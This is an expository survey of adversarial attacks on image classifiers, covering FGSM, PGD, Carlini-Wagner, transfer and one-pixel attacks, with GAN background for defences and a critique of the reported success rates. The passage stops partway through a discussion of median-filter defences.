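# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and defences based on generative adversarial networks

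## How image classifiers are attacked, and what a GAN is

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier assign the wrong label, although a person would see little or no difference between the two images. Ordinary neural networks are so vulnerable to these changes that researchers have spent more than a decade proposing defences and breaking them. Some defences use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of neural networks trained together until one can produce realistic images. These defences replace each incoming image with a similar one that the GAN can produce, then pass the replacement to the classifier, in the hope that it no longer contains the attacker's change.

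### Classifiers and the usual test images

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A classifier is a function that turns such a list $x$ into a label, and a neural network does it in two stages. First it computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$. A final step, the softmax, converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

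$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

People read these numbers as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest one.

Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the correct label $y$ gets a low probability. The common choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of that probability. To reduce the loss, the training program computes its gradient with respect to the weights. The same calculation, carried one step further back, gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, which is the starting point for most attacks. This gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

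Five image datasets recur in the experiments. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows shoes, shirts and other clothing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including frogs, trucks and airplanes. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, labelled with attributes such as hair colour. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a typical classifier for it takes in 299 by 299 colour pixels, or 268,203 numbers.

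### The discovery

Two groups reported the weakness in 2013. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) is a 2013 conference paper whose online copy dates from 2017. It approached the problem from computer security, where spammers had long reworded their messages to get past filters. Its classifier gave each input a score $g(x)$, positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. Starting from a malicious sample, Biggio and colleagues used gradient descent to find the input with the lowest score within a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ of the original. They tested this on handwritten digits and on a detector of malware in PDF files. They sought the lowest score, rather than one just below zero, because a defender could catch inputs just below zero by moving the threshold slightly. They also added a term that drew the search towards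 known legitimate samples, because the score means little far from any training data and a search there may stall without evading the classifier.

In December of the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ such that the network labels $x + r$ as $l$ and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the loss for label $l$, trying different weights. The method worked on every image and every network they tried. Their best-known figure shows altered versions of unrelated photographs that the network labels "ostrich".

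They also compared adversarial changes with random noise. On a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, about 50% larger, caused no errors in that network. The direction of the change causes the errors, and a random change almost never points in that direction.

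### Budgets and attackers

A perturbation normally counts as small if it stays within a budget, which limits the size of the change $\delta$ under some norm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms used in nearly all of the literature. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ. $L_2$ is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and it can stay small when many pixels change slightly. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 0.1. All three are poor approximations of human eyesight. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is invisible but is a large change under any of them. Carlini and Wagner declined to call any of the three the right one. The customary $L_\infty$ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10,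 and Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), still uses them.

The budget is one part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker knows, may query and may change. A white-box attacker knows the design and weights of the classifier and any defence in front of it. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, or works from a substitute model. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues made nearly the same distinction between what they called perfect and limited knowledge.

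Finally, an adaptive attacker designs the attack after the defence is fixed and targets that defence specifically. Defensive distillation shows why this matters. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first network instead of on plain labels, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed new attacks against distillation and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images. The older attacks had failed to find examples that already existed. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack, is therefore only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

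### Three attacks that use the gradient

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Then the attacker throws away the gradient's size, keeps its sign, and brightens or darkens every pixel by exactly $\epsilon$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget this is the best possible move if the loss is a linear function of the pixels, since each pixel has its own allowance and there is no reason to leave any of it unspent. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the method drove a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% error. A deeper network, of a type called maxout,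 misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. (A budget of 0.25 sounds generous, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people read the altered digits without trouble.)

Real networks are only roughly linear, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, in the form

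$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that gives the method its name. If a step moves a pixel outside its allowed range, the projection moves it back to the nearest allowed value. The search starts from a random point within the allowed range. On MNIST they used 40 steps of 0.01, enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit of 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2 with a limit of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255.

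A search of this kind might easily stop at a mediocre local maximum, so they restarted it 100,000 times around each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart but had almost the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that a gradient search would miss. The conjecture also assumes that the gradient is informative, which is a substantial assumption for a classifier with an elaborate defence in front of it.

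FGSM and PGD look for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. The Carlini and Wagner attack turns the problem round and looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. In its $L_2$ version it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The second term compares the logit of the target class with the largest of the other logits. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches its minimum exactly when the target logit is the largest. When $\kappa$ is positive, the target logit must exceed the others by a margin.

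To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attacker writes $x' = \tfrac12(\tanh w + 1)$ and searches over $w$, which is unconstrained. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to changing the label relative to keeping the perturbation small. If $c$ is too small, the label never changes; if it is too large, the search overshoots the decision boundary and the perturbation is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner allowed 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps each, for a total of up to 200,000 steps, compared with one for FGSM.

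Much of the attack's strength comes from its use of logits. When a network is confident, the softmax is almost flat, so an objective built on probabilities has almost no slope near the original image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about $2^{-20}$ there for one such objective, against $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial example, so no single $c$ suits both places. They tried seven objectives, and the best found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original than the worst, cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly used. On ImageNet they could fool a classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

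### Attacks through a substitute

All three methods need the gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. Such an attacker can instead gather suitable inputs, have the target label them, train a substitute network on those labels, run a white-box attack on the substitute, and submit the results to the target. Biggio and colleagues described this method in 2013. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), 2,000 label queries were enough to train substitutes with eight hidden layers. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used 800. A commercial classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of their adversarial examples, and one from Google misclassified 88.94%.

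Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed that adversarial examples made for one network can fool another because networks trained for the same task all come to resemble the same simple linear classifier, and so are vulnerable to the same changes to an image. In their test, when a maxout network and a plain softmax classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear, matched the maxout network's mistakes 54.3% of the time.

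Transfer attacks are still weaker than white-box attacks. The minimal perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues often failed to carry over. Of those made for a network with 200 units per layer, 20.3% fooled one with 100 units per layer, and only 6.6% transferred in the other direction. Raising $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack helps, because an example that fools the substitute by a wide margin can lose some of that margin on the target and still fool it. A defence tested only against transfer attacks can therefore look stronger than it is. One hardened CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under a seven-step white-box PGD attack, 64.2% when the attack came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when it came from a copy without the hardening. Testing with only the last of these would have overstated the network's white-box accuracy by 36 percentage points.

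### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation for all this does not require a deep network. It applies even to a linear score $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$ with 784 inputs, as for an MNIST digit, where every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. (This ignores the fact that a pixel already at 0 cannot get darker.) The score rises most if the attacker adds 0.1 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.1 wherever it is negative. Each pixel then raises the score by $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, for a total of $784 \times 0.001 = 0.784$.

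If a coin flip decides the sign of each change instead, the contributions are as large as before but mostly cancel. The score does not move on average, and its typical deviation is $\sqrt{784} \times 0.001 = 0.028$. The two changes are the same size in every norm, with an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1, an $L_2$ length of 2.8 and an $L_0$ count of 784, but the first has 28 times the effect of the random one. This factor is the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the size of the weights, so it would be about 518 for an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 inputs.

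This explains why networks that noise barely affects can be fooled by a much smaller adversarial change, and why a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign is so effective. For a truly linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change within an $L_\infty$ budget. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error of a logistic regression classifying 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The explanation fits $L_\infty$ budgets best, because they let every pixel change a little, but it fits small $L_0$ budgets poorly. In the example above, changing a single pixel from black to white shifts the score by only 0.01.

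Researchers disagree about whether deep networks are linear enough for the argument to hold. A modern network is typically piecewise linear, meaning that pixel space divides into many regions and the network is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different regions, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. That seems right for the strict version of the explanation, but the argument requires only approximate linearity along the attacker's path. A curve made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight, and Carlini and Wagner found that the target logit rose almost in a line, with a correlation above 0.9, as they moved step by step from an image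 to its adversarial example.

A more serious gap is that the arithmetic takes the weights as given. A larger image also gives the genuine signal more inputs to add up over, so the distance between the classes may grow along with the attacker's reach. High dimension explains why the worst direction is more effective than a random one, but not why the boundary between classes runs so close to ordinary images. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) proposes that the boundary can separate the training images correctly and still lie at such a slant to them that a short step crosses it. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the weights reflect real but fragile features, patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. They trained a network on adversarially altered images labelled with the attacker's wrong labels, and it classified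 ordinary test images far better than chance. If they are right, a classifier is vulnerable partly because it has learned its task well, and removing the weakness will reduce accuracy somewhat. GAN-based defences depend on a further view, that adversarial images lie off the image manifold, the thin region of pixel space where natural images supposedly sit.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

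$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and in the outer part, the trainer looks for weights that keep this loss low on average. In practice, each round of training takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current weights, and updates the weights on the altered images with their correct labels. With seven PGD steps, each round needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

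The inner attack has to be strong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy cut a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at large budgets, the networks learned to classify the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD gave an MNIST network 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest white-box attack. For CIFAR-10 the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, though later methods have raised the second considerably. The same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training with PGD lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. It also required a large network, because small ones trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

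A small inner maximum guarantees that no allowed change can fool the network. But PGD only estimates that maximum from below, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the search. It also covers little beyond the chosen budget. For example, the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3. Some researchers now question the formula itself. In one chapter of the thesis, Robey argues for a non-zero-sum version, in which the attacker and trainer no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions.

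Unlike adversarial training, which changes the classifier, GAN-based defences mostly leave the classifier as it is and repair the image. This requires some model of what images look like, but having such a model doesn't by itself protect against attacks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested this early on with a generative model that could also classify digits, and it had an error rate of 97.5% on images altered with FGSM.

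### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as a way of producing new images that resemble a given collection. It consists of two networks. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a short vector of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real collection. They train against each other on one objective:

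$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator recognises real images, and the second is high when it rejects generated ones. Training alternates between two steps. The program draws a batch of real images and a batch of codes and adjusts $D$ to raise the objective, then draws fresh codes and adjusts $G$ to lower it, using the gradient that comes back through $D$. "Generative Adversarial Nets" compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. It proves that, with unlimited capacity, training ends when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere.

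The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" refers to the contest between two networks during training, not to adversarial examples. The training does not attack a classifier, and a successful generator makes ordinary-looking digits or faces. The two terms are easy to confuse because they were introduced within a year of each other and Ian Goodfellow was an author of the founding papers on both. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook with an October 2026 date on its title page and a preface from 2020, still describes GANs as generating adversarial examples. GANs can be used for that, among many other things. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, covers a method by Zhao and colleagues that trains a GAN together with an "inverter", a network that maps an image back to a latent code. The method then attacks the target classifier by searching for a nearby code whose image the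 classifier labels differently, using the GAN only to supply the images.

Early GANs were hard to train. If the discriminator gets too good, its output is flat around the generated images and the generator receives no useful gradient. The generator may also collapse, turning many different codes into the same few images. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) traced much of the trouble to how the original objective measures the gap between real and generated images. Suppose all the real data lie on one vertical line in the plane and all the generated data on a parallel line at distance $\theta$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the original objective in effect minimises, equals $\log 2$ for every nonzero $\theta$, so its gradient there is zero and cannot guide the generator. The Wasserstein or earth-mover distance, the least amount of mass times distance needed to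 shift one distribution onto the other, is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the generated line moves towards the real one.

They therefore swapped the discriminator for a critic $f$, which returns an unrestricted score instead of a probability:

$$\min_G \max_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[f(G(z))\big]$$

The maximum is taken over functions whose slope never exceeds 1, and it equals the earth-mover distance. They updated the critic five times for each generator update, and after each critic update they clipped every one of its weights to between $-0.01$ and $0.01$. Clipping bounds the critic's slope at some constant, so the maximum gives the distance up to a scale factor. They called it a "clearly terrible way" to bound the slope. Gulrajani and colleagues replaced it with a penalty on the critic's gradient in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017).

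The part of a trained GAN that matters for a defence is the generator's range, the set of all images $G(z)$ that it can produce. This set has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives the example of a generator that makes images of 64 by 64 pixels from 100 random numbers. Those numbers fix all 4,096 pixels, so the images can vary in at most 100 independent ways. This limit needs a proof, because some continuous curves fill a whole square. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that a generator built from the usual network layers cannot fill a higher-dimensional space in this way. Its range fits inside a countable collection of smooth surfaces, none with more dimensions than the latent code, and has zero volume in pixel space.

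An attacker who alters pixels freely will therefore almost always produce an image outside the generator's range, which makes the range attractive as a filter. Almost every real photograph also lies outside the range, so replacing an image with a generated one alters clean images too. Although the range has zero volume, it can still pass close to many images, including ones an attacker has chosen, just as a thin sheet with enough folds can pass close to many points.

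## The one-pixel attack and its successors

The smallest attack under the $L_0$ norm changes one pixel, which the attacker may set to any colour. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) showed that this is often enough to change the label a classifier gives a small colour photograph. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already tried single pixels, but only as the starting point for an attack that changed about 30. The one-pixel attack looks like the easiest case for a defence that repairs images, because only one pixel needs to be restored.

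### How the search works

In a targeted attack, the attacker looks for the change $e$ that solves

$$\max_e \; f_t(x+e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le 1$$

where $f_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class $t$. Changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as a single change. Nothing limits how far those values move. PGD searches a small box around the image, whereas the one-pixel attack follows a few directions all the way to the edge of pixel space.

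Five numbers describe a candidate attack: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values, $(x, y, R, G, B)$. Su and colleagues search for them with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidates and improves them by trial and error. The program starts with 400 random candidates. It draws their positions evenly from the whole image and their colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127. In each generation it then makes one new candidate, a child, for each of the 400 places in the population, by picking three existing candidates at random and combining them:

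$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r1}(g) + F\,\big(x_{r2}(g) - x_{r3}(g)\big), \qquad F = 0.5$$

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a cat as a dog, and the program has picked these three candidates (the numbers are invented):

- $x_{r1} = (9, 21, 190, 45, 60)$
- $x_{r2} = (14, 18, 250, 100, 30)$
- $x_{r3} = (6, 22, 150, 120, 90)$

The difference between the last two is $(8, -4, 100, -20, -60)$, and half of it is $(4, -2, 50, -10, -30)$. Adding this to $x_{r1}$ gives the child $(13, 19, 240, 35, 30)$, a bright red pixel in column 13 and row 19. The program paints this pixel into the cat photograph and sends the result to the classifier. If the candidate in place $i$ had reached a probability of 0.12 for "dog", a child that reaches 0.31 replaces it, while a child that reaches only 0.08 is discarded. Each child competes only with the candidate in its own place, so one early success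 does not replace the whole population.

The method also needs no schedule for the step size. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences between them are large. As they gather around a few promising pixels, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. (Some versions of the paper print a plus sign inside the bracket. This must be a misprint, since a plus sign would on average double every coordinate and push the candidates out of the image.) Many forms of differential evolution also use crossover, in which the child keeps some numbers from the candidate it competes with, but Su, Vargas and Sakurai left this out. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) later compared other variants in an attack that changes several pixels.

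The search runs for at most 100 generations and uses a fitness function to choose between each child and its parent. On CIFAR-10, this function is the probability of the target class, and in the main experiment the search stops early once this exceeds 90%. On ImageNet, the attack has no target class, so it lowers the probability of the true class instead. The search stops early when this falls below 5%, and the attack succeeds if another class then has the highest probability.

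The attack requires the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients or weights. If a service returned only labels, the search could not compare candidates. The attack makes 400 queries for the first population and 400 for each generation, or 40,400 in a run that never stops early. The averages were lower, between 12,400 and 20,000 for three CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 for ImageNet. But the untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 come from nine targeted runs per image, one for each wrong class, which could take over 360,000 queries in total.

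That is a lot of queries for a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 1,024 pixels. A program could try every pixel in the eight most extreme colours (every channel at either 0 or 255) with 8,192 queries, though it would miss any success that depends on an intermediate colour. The ImageNet images in this experiment, however, had 227 by 227 pixels, or 51,529 in all, so even a full run could not try every pixel once.

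### What the success rates measure

Su and colleagues attacked three networks on two sets of CIFAR-10 images, the original test set and a set from a Kaggle competition. As a baseline, they also changed random pixels in the Kaggle images to random colours.

| Network | Kaggle images | Kaggle images, random changes | Original CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
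| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The results on the two sets differ mostly because the images do. Su and colleagues found that many of the 300,000 Kaggle images were rotated, clipped or blurred, or had random bad pixels. A classifier is less sure of such images, so many lie close to a boundary between classes. The Kaggle experiment also included images that the network already misclassified, while the experiment on the original set used only images it classified correctly. The networks differed slightly too, because the researchers modified and retrained them between the experiments.

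Counting nine targeted runs as one untargeted attack does not explain the gap. On the original set, the paper reports rates for the All Convolutional Network of 22.67% from targeted runs and 22.60% from a true untargeted attack. The random baseline also suggests that the images explain the gap. If random changes to single pixels can relabel half of them, the classifier's predictions for those images were fragile to begin with. (The number of random changes is unclear, because the paper gives both 100 tries per image and a budget of 80,000 evaluations.) For ordinary images that the network classifies correctly, the rates of 23% to 35% are the better guide.

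On ImageNet the attack changed the label of 16.04% of images for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that classified only 57% of the unaltered images correctly. The average confidence in the wrong label was 22.91%, which can be the highest probability because the other 77% is divided among 999 classes. Su and colleagues describe the result as a nearly uniform distribution, but this is an overstatement, since a uniform distribution would give each class 0.1%. The average does imply that the attack mostly produced wrong labels with low confidence and rarely with high confidence. The fitness function did not require high confidence in a wrong label, because it measured only the probability of the true class.

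Other versions of the paper, and at least one survey, give different figures. The abstract of the first version, from October 2017, gives a success rate of 73.8% and a confidence of 98.7%. That version covers a single network, and its search continued until the target class reached 99%, which largely explains the high confidence. The latest version gives a mean success rate of 67.97% for the three networks on the Kaggle images, and 71.66% for Network in Network alone. The version that gives 72.85% for that network has a mean of 68.36%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) quotes a success rate of 70.97% and a confidence of 97.47%, neither of which matches the figures above.

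The decimal places in the ImageNet success rate are not very reliable. One version of the paper reports 150 images and another 105, both with a success rate of 16.04%, but neither number of images can produce that percentage (17 out of 106 would). With samples of this size, chance alone could move the rate by six or seven points in either direction.

The results for three and five pixels also need care, because the paper is inconsistent about which network each attack targeted. The table in the latest version gives untargeted success rates of 86.53% for three pixels and 86.34% for five. According to its caption, the three-pixel attack ran on the All Convolutional Network and the five-pixel attack on Network in Network, but the text describes both as tests of the former. In the first version, where all three attacks targeted the same network, the rates rose from 73.8% for one pixel to 82.0%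 for three and 87.3% for five. This rise is expected, because a five-pixel attacker can always leave two pixels almost unchanged.

Another table compares the method with stronger attacks on the original CIFAR-10 images. FGSM, which alters all 1,024 pixels, succeeded on more than 90% of the images, and Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's method on about 98% with 30 to 33 pixels. According to the caption, one pixel is enough for "most of the natural images", but the one-pixel success rates in the same table are 35.20% and 31.40%.

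### How one pixel's effect spreads

Su and colleagues took their results as a sign that adversarial examples might not require many small changes that add up, contrary to the linear explanation. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) then traced the altered pixel's effect through a ResNet, a deep convolutional network.

Each layer of such a network turns the image into a stack of grids, called feature maps, in which every value depends on a small patch of the layer before. Vargas and Su ran the clean and the altered image through the network and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other. At each position they kept the largest difference across the stack:

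$$PM_i = \max_k \big(FM_{i,k} - FM^{adv}_{i,k}\big)$$

where $i$ is the layer and $k$ the map within it. They called the result a propagation map. In a successful attack the difference starts as a spot and widens from layer to layer, until it strongly affects more than a quarter of the last map. In places it comes close to the largest value that the layer had produced for the clean image.

A one-pixel change inevitably spreads to some extent as it passes through the network. If each value depends on a 3 by 3 patch of the previous layer, the change can affect 3 by 3 values after one layer, 5 by 5 after two and 33 by 33 after sixteen, which is more than a whole CIFAR-10 image. Spreading therefore does not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Vargas and Su found that some failed changes faded away, but others spread as strongly as the successful ones. One of these lowered the confidence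 in the correct label from 99% to 52%, and another, with a similar map, only from 100% to 99%. The average maps for 318 successes and 682 failures looked much alike, except that the failures tended to start farther from the centre of the image. The maps show that one pixel can affect the whole network, but they do not explain why it changes the label of one image and not another.

In their second experiment, Vargas and Su moved each successful change, with the same colour, to one of the eight neighbouring pixels. It still worked 31.3% of the time on ResNet and 33.1% on LeNet, an older and smaller network, compared with 3.1% and 4.9% when they moved it to a random pixel. They concluded that the weak spot is a receptive field, the patch of the image that a unit in the network responds to, rather than a single pixel. This is consistent with the results, because neighbouring pixels share most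 of their receptive fields. It also means that a defence cannot rely on displacing the changed pixel by a pixel or so, for example by shifting the image slightly.

### Stronger sparse attacks

Later work either reduced the number of queries needed for a one-pixel attack or improved attacks that change a few dozen pixels. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) took the first approach, using a synthesiser called OPPSLA to fill in the blanks in a fixed template for a short attack program. The finished program often needs an order of magnitude fewer queries than earlier attacks, and an attacker can reuse it on other classifiers, whereas differential evolution starts afresh with every image. The paper also reports what was then the best success rate.

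For larger budgets, *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) drops the population. It picks $k$ pixels at random and gives each one an extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1. At each step it swaps some of these pixels for new random ones, also in extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the loss falls. The share of pixels it swaps shrinks over time, so the search starts with large changes and makes smaller ones as it proceeds.

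Sparse-RS raised the error of two ordinary ImageNet networks to 98.2% and 95.8% by changing 50 pixels, using at most 10,000 queries. The best attack with full access to the gradients, a version of PGD for sparse changes, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled one of the networks on every image, after a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25. Fifty pixels are about 0.1% of an ImageNet image, the same share as one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. The low success rate of the one-pixel attack on ImageNet is therefore a poor measure of how well classifiers of large images resist sparse changes in general.

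It is unusual for a black-box attack to beat one that sees the gradient. Croce and colleagues put it down to the shape of the budget. Choosing which pixels to change is an all-or-nothing matter, and gradient methods are made for quantities that vary smoothly. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), from November, gives a more exact account. Let $m$ be the classifier's margin, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, and let $g_i$ be its gradient at pixel $i$. If the attacker changes that pixel by $v$, the gradient predicts a change in margin of $\langle g_i, v\rangle$, and the true change $\Delta m$ satisfies

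$$|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

where $C$ is the number of colour channels and $\lambda_i$ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. In an $L_\infty$ attack each pixel moves a little and the error stays small. Here a pixel may go from black to white, and the error can be larger than the prediction. The paper measured the correlation between predicted and true changes. It was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet networks. For changes to single pixels, then, the linear approximation behind FGSM is close to useless as a measure of size.

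The gradient's sign still indicates fairly well which extreme colour a pixel should take. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses the sign to choose the colour, follows the gradient's ranking of the pixels only loosely, and keeps a change only if the true loss improves. This last rule matters most. In a simplified model with 1,024 pixels, of which 50 are helpful, an attacker who may change 20 pixels and needs 10 of them to be helpful would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps by accepting every random proposal, but would need only about 300 steps by keeping only improvements. In the experiments, accepting every proposal left 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images correctly classified than keeping only improvements did.

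The current standard test for sparse attacks, sparse-AutoAttack, combines Sparse-RS with two versions of sparse PGD and succeeds on an image if any of them fools the classifier. In 17 of 18 settings, the new attack beat this ensemble or came within one point of it, using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

### Modern networks and medical images

Nearly everything known about the one-pixel attack comes from experiments on convolutional networks, most of them old. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) examined 32 studies and found virtually no standardised measurements on vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many applications, or on the image encoders of multimodal models. They warn that this lack of measurements is not evidence that these models are robust. Only two of the studies came with complete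 code.

There is more evidence on attacks that change somewhat more pixels. *GreedyPixel* (2025), an attack that alters pixels one at a time, kept a high success rate on a standard vision transformer. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, when attacks were allowed to change 50 pixels on XCiT, an ImageNet transformer, sparse PGD left 30.5% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS left 40.3%. Transformers are clearly vulnerable to sparse attacks, but how often a single pixel fools one remains unknown.

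The medical results also concern small images. In one study in the review by Morshed and colleagues, the attacker altered 64-by-64-pixel patches from breast tumour slides. The classifier sorts these patches into normal tissue and dividing cells, which are a sign of an aggressive tumour. The review reports a success rate of 91% for making dividing cells look normal, with the classifier's confidence falling from 0.96 to 0.10. Making normal tissue look like dividing cells was much harder. The easier attack is also the more dangerous one for a hospital, because it hides disease. In another study, one-pixel changes lowered a medical classifier's accuracy from 88% to 69%.

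These figures are second-hand, and the review is careless in places. For example, one of its tables includes a conclusion about greyscale images based on the tumour slides, which another table correctly lists as colour. The threat model is also rather artificial, because someone able to edit one pixel of a hospital's images could usually edit more.

### Defences against a few altered pixels

Su and colleagues did not expect their attack to survive smoothing or noise reduction any better than other sparse attacks. A median filter, for example, suppresses a single extreme pixel because it replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, often a 3 by 3 window. If the grey values in a window are 100, 102, 103, 105, 106, 108, 110, 111 and 113, the median is 106. Changing the 103 to 255 raises the median only to 108. A single changed pixel, however extreme, can shift the median no further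 than the next value in the ordering. The attacker would have to control five of the nine pixels to dictate the result.

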